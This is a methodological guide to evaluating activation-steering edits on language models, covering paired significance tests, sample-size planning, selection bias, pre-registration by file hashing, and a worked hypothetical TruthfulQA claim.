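Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, worked in nearly this order to steer seven behaviours, including hallucination and sycophancy, in four open models. Raj derived the directions from one set of questions and chose the layer using a second. Raj then picked the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three capability benchmarks within a fixed budget, froze the edit, and scored it on untouched questions, never revising a choice after a failure there. Across 109 frozen edits, the average probability of the target answer moved by 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the test questions. Selection evidently caused little bias here, where the effects were large and the measure was an average probability, which is less noisy than right-or-wrong marks.

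The claim in step 1 should be specific enough for a test to disprove, such as "On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this edit raises the share of written answers that are both truthful and informative by at least 5 points on new questions like TruthfulQA's." The metric also has to match the intended use. Raj's hallucination edits usually worked on two-option questions, but in free writing, pushing toward hallucination and pushing away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. A gain in MC1 is therefore weak support for a claim about written answers.

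### Paired comparisons and the number of questions

Suppose the unedited model gets 35% of the questions right and the edited model gets 40%. If their marks differ on 20% of the questions, the edit has corrected 12.5% and spoiled 7.5%. A paired comparison works from these changes, question by question. With $d$ for the share of questions on which the marks differ, $g$ for the gain and $n$ for the number of questions, the standard error of the gain is

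$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}.$$

On 817 questions this gives 1.6 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.4, because it leaves out the models' tendency to miss the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra answers.

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's. Its p-value is the chance of seeing a split between corrected and spoiled questions at least as uneven as the one observed if the edit made no difference overall.

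Planning the test requires two error rates. At the 5% level, an edit with no effect will appear to have one in 5% of tests. With 80% power, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as a common minimum, a real gain of the chosen size will reach significance in 80% of tests. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of questions, which in the notation above is

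$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-g^2)}{g^2}.$$

When the marks differ on 20% of questions, detecting a 5-point gain requires $7.85 \times 0.1975 / 0.0025$, or about 620 questions. Detecting a 2-point gain requires about 3,900.

| Questions with different marks | Needed for a 5-point gain | Needed for a 2-point gain | Smallest detectable gain, 817 questions | Smallest detectable gain, 409 questions |
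|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 970 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 10% | 310 | 1,950 | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 20% | 620 | 3,900 | 4.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 30% | 930 | 5,900 | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

TruthfulQA is therefore large enough to confirm a 5-point gain at 20% disagreement if cross-validation tests on every question, but not if the developer holds out only half of them. Confirming a 2-point gain would take almost five times as many questions as TruthfulQA has, unless the two edits being compared agree on nearly every question. Cross-validated intervals are especially unreliable for such comparisons. Even the 817-question column is somewhat optimistic, because the edits from different folds are fitted on mostly the same questions.

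The developer can estimate $d$ from the development questions. Online calculators can mislead, because many assume two separate groups of questions. Kotawala tried five tools and formulas on a comparison of 65% with 60%, where the two models' marks had a correlation of 0.3. The correct answer was 1,028 questions, but with three of the five, a user who multiplied the figure for one group by one minus the correlation would get 515.

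A result that only just reaches significance also comes from a test that is too small. At a p-value of 0.05, the benchmark has about half the questions needed to detect a gain of the observed size with 80% power. If the true gain equals the observed one, repeating the test with the same number of new questions would reach significance only about half the time.

Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, measured how misleading small tests can be. Lin compared ways of helping models answer questions about long videos, first on 200 questions used in development and then on the full set of 900. Three of the four differences were larger on the 200 questions, up to 3.8 times as large, and one changed sign. One gain fell from 6.5 points to 1.7. Some of the shrinkage may come from having developed the system on those 200 questions, but chance alone could also distort the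 results substantially. When Lin drew random sets of 200 from the 900, 35.8% reversed the sign of the full-set result. The smallest gains that 200 questions could reliably detect were between 8.3 and 10.4 points.

### Reserving questions, tuning and logging

If the sample-size calculation requires more questions than the benchmark has, the developer can write new ones, design the study to detect only a larger gain, or call the study exploratory. Lowering the power target after seeing the required sample size defeats the purpose of the calculation.

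With a single split, it helps to keep part of the test set unused in case a bug spoils the main test. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* divides its 409 held-out TruthfulQA questions into sets of 204 and 205, and a developer could run the main test on one and save the other. The smaller test is less precise, though. At 20% disagreement, 205 questions can reliably detect only gains of 8.6 points or more.

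The search space is a written list of settings for each method, and it can be long. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) lists four thresholds and 26 strengths (0 to 250 in steps of 10) for its six multiple-choice tasks, which makes 104 combinations. The baselines need an equal search. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes running the same sweep for all baselines as for the new method. If the methods have different options, the developer can give each one the same number of trials and vary its settings over a sensible range.

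The log should have one line for each score, with the date, the exact setting, the questions and the result. This includes partial scores from crashed runs and scores from versions that the team abandoned. If a custodian holds a hidden test set, the log should also cover queries to it, and it is safer for the custodian to return a single pass-or-fail answer than a list of scores by task.

### Freezing the files

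The developer records a SHA-256 hash for each file that could affect the result. These files contain the steering directions, heads, strength, prompt, decoding options, question list, judge's instructions and scoring script. The record also covers the baselines. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicts between what a model knows and what it reads, put its system, baseline commands, data files, scorer and hypotheses into one hashed record before producing any test output. The main hypothesis then failed on one dataset, at −1.2 points, and held on another, at +6.8. Because the hypothesis was already on record, the paper could not narrow its claim to the second dataset without readers being able to see the change.

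A developer can freeze the protocol in two stages. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) describes fixing the data split, candidate settings, selection criteria and budget before a pilot, then fixing the final settings before the confirmation run. Its code would not run if anyone had modified it after the freeze. Two stages suit activation edits because the developer can't know the best strength at the start but can know how to choose it. Nested cross-validation produces a separate edit for each fold, so the developer fixes the folds, seeds, settings and code in the first stage, then hashes each fold's edit before scoring it.

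Software can also guard against accidental use of the test set. In two of the studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which concerns models of fluid flow, the program opened the test data only if the final evaluation script was running and the registered plan was unchanged. The paper marks each result as confirmatory or exploratory, so readers can tell planned tests from later discoveries.

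A hash does not show when someone made the file or whether they had already seen the test scores. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) acknowledges that its freeze times exist only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp. Posting the hash on a public registry solves the timing problem but does not rule out that someone saw the scores beforehand. The same study required any bug fix that changed the requests, parsing, scoring or order of calls to start a separate set of results. A developer who finds a bug after scoring should likewise keep and report both runs.

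### Intervals, seeds and several metrics

The main result is the gain with its 95% interval, $g \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, along with the number of questions the edit corrected and the number it spoiled. If some questions are related, the developer first adds up the differences within each group. Writing $D_i$ for the edited mark minus the unedited mark on question $i$,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c}(D_i - g)\Bigr)^2},$$

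where $c$ runs over the groups. Miller found that grouping made the standard error of a model's score three times as large on one reading benchmark, where many questions shared a passage. TruthfulQA has few near-copies, so the effect should be smaller unless the gain is concentrated in a few topics. Kotawala found such a case on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. One model's lead over another seemed to need only 432 questions to confirm, but the estimate rose to 13,621 after allowing for differences between subjects.

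The developer needs another method for True\*Info because it is the product of two averages. The developer can draw question groups at random with replacement, recompute both models' True\*Info on each draw, and take the middle 95% of the differences. The developer has to use the same draws for both models to keep the benefit of pairing.

Repeated runs help when the model samples its answers or when the edit depends on a random split. The developer fixes the seeds in advance, averages each question's marks over the runs, and compares the averages. Five runs on 817 questions still give a sample size of 817. In Miller's 198-question example, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further runs would reduce it only slightly, because the result would still depend on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. The report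 should also give the spread between seeds, which was about 5 points of True\*Info for ITI on LLaMA-7B.

Testing an edit on several metrics makes it more likely that at least one will show a gain by chance. If a gain on any of MC1, MC2 or True\*Info would confirm the claim, the simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by three. This raises the number of questions needed to detect a 5-point gain from 620 to about 830, slightly more than TruthfulQA has. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala puts the increase at a factor of 2.1, which here means about 1,300 questions. A single main metric named in advance needs no such correction. A study with hundreds of comparisons can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies it jointly to the 408 comparisons in its main cross-lingual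 analysis.

Side effects need a different kind of test, because a small test often misses a real loss. Raj's frozen edits lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10.2 points on average. But each test had only 64 problems, and in 42 of 56 cases the interval included zero. Reporting "no significant loss" in those cases would have wrongly reassured readers.

For the benchmarks that the edits had to avoid harming, Raj used a stricter rule, requiring the lower end of the interval to stay above the permitted loss. With a permitted loss of 1 point, 9 of 24 edits met this rule and kept their effect on new questions. With 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Raj notes that some failures at 1 point may be due to wide intervals rather than real damage. To have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless edit lowers the score by less than 3 points, a developer needs about 870 questions if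 the marks with and without the edit differ on 10% of them.

### A reporting table and an invented claim

Suppose a paper introduces an edit that raises an 8-billion-parameter model's MC1 from 35.0% to 39.0%, while ITI reaches 36.0%. The table lists what any such paper should report and what this hypothetical one provides.

| Row | What to report | The invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on | Questions behind the directions, probes and head ranking | Four of five folds, split by question |
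| Chosen on | Questions behind every other choice | The same five folds that it reports |
| Scored on | Number of questions and groups | All 817 questions |
| Settings tried | Count for each method, with abandoned versions | 40 for the new edit, one for ITI |
| Test queries made | How often anyone scored the test questions, and what they saw | At least 40 |
| Checkpoint origin | File, hash and fitting questions | Public ITI checkpoint fitted on all 817 questions |
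| Controls | Score of each control edit and tuned prompt | A random direction, which gained nothing |
| Side effects | Change on other tasks, with intervals | No change on 200 MMLU questions, no interval |
| Result | Gain, interval, questions corrected and spoiled | 4.0 points; 66 corrected, 33 spoiled |

First, we calculate the paired standard error. The marks differ on 99 questions (12%), so the standard error is 1.2 points and the interval runs from 1.7 to 6.4 points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001. These results would be good evidence for the edit if the developer had fixed it in advance.

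But this edit was the best of 40 settings on the same questions used to report its gain. If the settings were equally good and any two differed on about 37 questions, the selection bias would be 1.1 points. It would be 3.6 points if the settings were independent, but the paper's own figures make that implausible. If no setting differs from the unedited model on more than 12% of questions, no two settings can differ on more than 24%, which limits the bias to about 2.6 points. Subtracting the bias leaves an estimated gain of 1.4 to 2.9 points, probably toward the upper end, since the 40 settings differ only in strength and head count. With a standard error of at least 1.2 points, the true gain could still be zero.

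The 3-point lead over ITI is harder to correct because the baseline has two faults that bias the lead in opposite directions. The ITI checkpoint was produced using the test answers, which may have raised its score and made the lead look smaller. Nobody tuned it for this comparison, which probably made the lead look larger. Subtracting the selection bias in the new edit leaves a lead of 0.4 to 1.9 points, and tuning ITI properly might eliminate that.

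The random-direction control and the MMLU side-effect test add little evidence. The control can rule out disturbance alone as the cause of a gain, but not a change in answer style. If the edit changes whether the answer is marked correct on 10% of the 200 MMLU questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends more than 4 percentage points either side of the estimate.

Rerunning both methods under nested cross-validation, with ITI refitted on the same folds and given the same 40 settings, would settle the question. With five outer folds and four inner ones, tuning takes about 131,000 question evaluations per method, but MC1 requires no written answers or judge.

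If the gain stays near 4 points in the rerun, selection contributed little and the original claim stands. If it falls to 1 or 2, most of the claimed gain came from choosing the winner on the test questions. The rerun may not establish that the remaining gain is real. At 12% disagreement, 817 questions are enough to reliably detect a gain of 3.4 points, but a true gain of 2.5 points would reach significance only about half the time. Confirming a 2.5-point gain with 80% power would take about 1,500 questions.

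### Whether the protocol costs too much

A developer with one graphics card can follow most of this protocol. Writing down the claim, grouping questions, keeping a log, hashing files and filling in the table might take a day or two and need almost no computing. The computing goes mainly into the search, which the developer can shrink. Nested tuning with 30 settings takes about 98,000 written answers for one method, and every baseline, control and seed adds more.

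One way to shrink it is to rank layers without running the edited model. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, project the fitting activations onto the steering direction at each layer and compute

$$d' = \frac{|\bar{x}_+ - \bar{x}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}},$$

the distance between the two classes' average projections divided by their typical spread. They then steer only at the layers with the highest values. A full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Using the three best layers took 15 runs and kept a median of 97% of the achievable gain over three models and five behaviours. Using only the best layer took five runs and kept 83%.

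The shortcut did worst on hallucination, the behaviour closest to truthfulness. The single best layer kept only 27% to 63% of the gain there, and the best three kept 68% to 100%. Each test set had 50 questions, so these percentages are rough. Three layers are still a reasonable choice for a small budget. Scoring 15 settings instead of 110 also reduces selection bias in the winning validation score by about a third.

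A minimum version for an ITI-style edit could look like this:

1. Write down the claim and main metric, and split the question groups once, into about 246 development and 571 test questions.
2. Compare ten settings of the new edit by cross-validation on the development questions. Do the same for ITI and for ten prompts that tell the unedited model to be careful about false premises.
3. Freeze the three winners and publish the hashes.
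4. Run them and the unedited model once on the test questions.
5. Publish the reporting table and the marks for every question.

This takes fewer than 10,000 written answers, because tuning uses $3 \times 10 \times 246 = 7{,}380$ and the test uses $4 \times 571 = 2{,}284$. At 20% disagreement it can reliably detect a gain of 5.2 points, well below the 10 or 20 points commonly reported in this field. It doesn't test new topics or measure how much the result depends on the split, and tuning on a small development set may lead to a poor choice of strength. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* found that tuning on very few samples gave results comparable to its full search, which is some reassurance on the last point.

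Supporting a claim of a 2-point gain at the same level of disagreement requires about 3,900 questions.

### Matching symptoms to causes

In Lin's video study, the runs meant to add speech transcripts on two datasets added no text, yet the gain pooled over three datasets was 4.7 points. An activation edit can fail in the same way if the code attaches it to the wrong layer. Before trying to explain a gain, a developer should check that the activations change by the intended amount.

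An edit can also pass its benchmark by favouring one kind of answer. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) steered a small Llama model that never recognised contradictions. Applying the edit only to contradiction problems raised accuracy on them to 100%, but applying it to problems the model had already been solving cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called most of them contradictions. A direction computed from shuffled labels also appeared to repair the original failure. A truthfulness edit that makes a model deny everything would produce similar results, so it helps to score separately the questions that the unedited model gets right.

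Sweeps over steering strength can also reveal side effects. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* finds that moderate strengths improve TruthfulQA for some methods, while larger ones can reduce how often the model's answers win on UltraFeedback, a test of general response quality. A jagged curve may only mean that the test is small. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) treats 10-point swings between neighbouring strengths as noise in a 20-question sweep.

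None of the symptoms below proves its cause, but each one suggests a check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The gain vanishes on regrouped folds | Near-copies on both sides of the split | Keep related questions together and refit |
| The gain shrinks when each fold chooses its own setting | Selection bias | Report the nested score |
| A released checkpoint beats the cross-validated average by several points | Fitting on the test questions | Score each question with an edit fitted without it |
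| The best strength differs by metric | The metrics reward different changes, or noise picked the winners | Report every metric at one strength |
| Scores jump between neighbouring strengths | Too few questions | Compute the paired standard error |
| The gain is much larger on the development subset | Choices fitted to that subset, or chance | Score only the other questions |
| The automatic judge sees a gain but people don't | Wording that the judge favours | Have people mark a random sample blind |
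| MC1 rises but written answers don't improve | The edit reorders fixed options only | Test written answers directly |
| Hard questions improve while easy ones get worse | A general push toward one kind of answer | Score questions the unedited model gets right |
| Shuffled labels work as well as real ones | A response habit, or labels that were not fully shuffled | Repeat the shuffle and compare answer wording |
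| A baseline scores far below its published result | Poor tuning, or different prompts and scoring | Refit it and reproduce the unedited score first |
| The gain remains with the edit switched off | A difference in prompt, decoding or scoring | Run both models through identical code |
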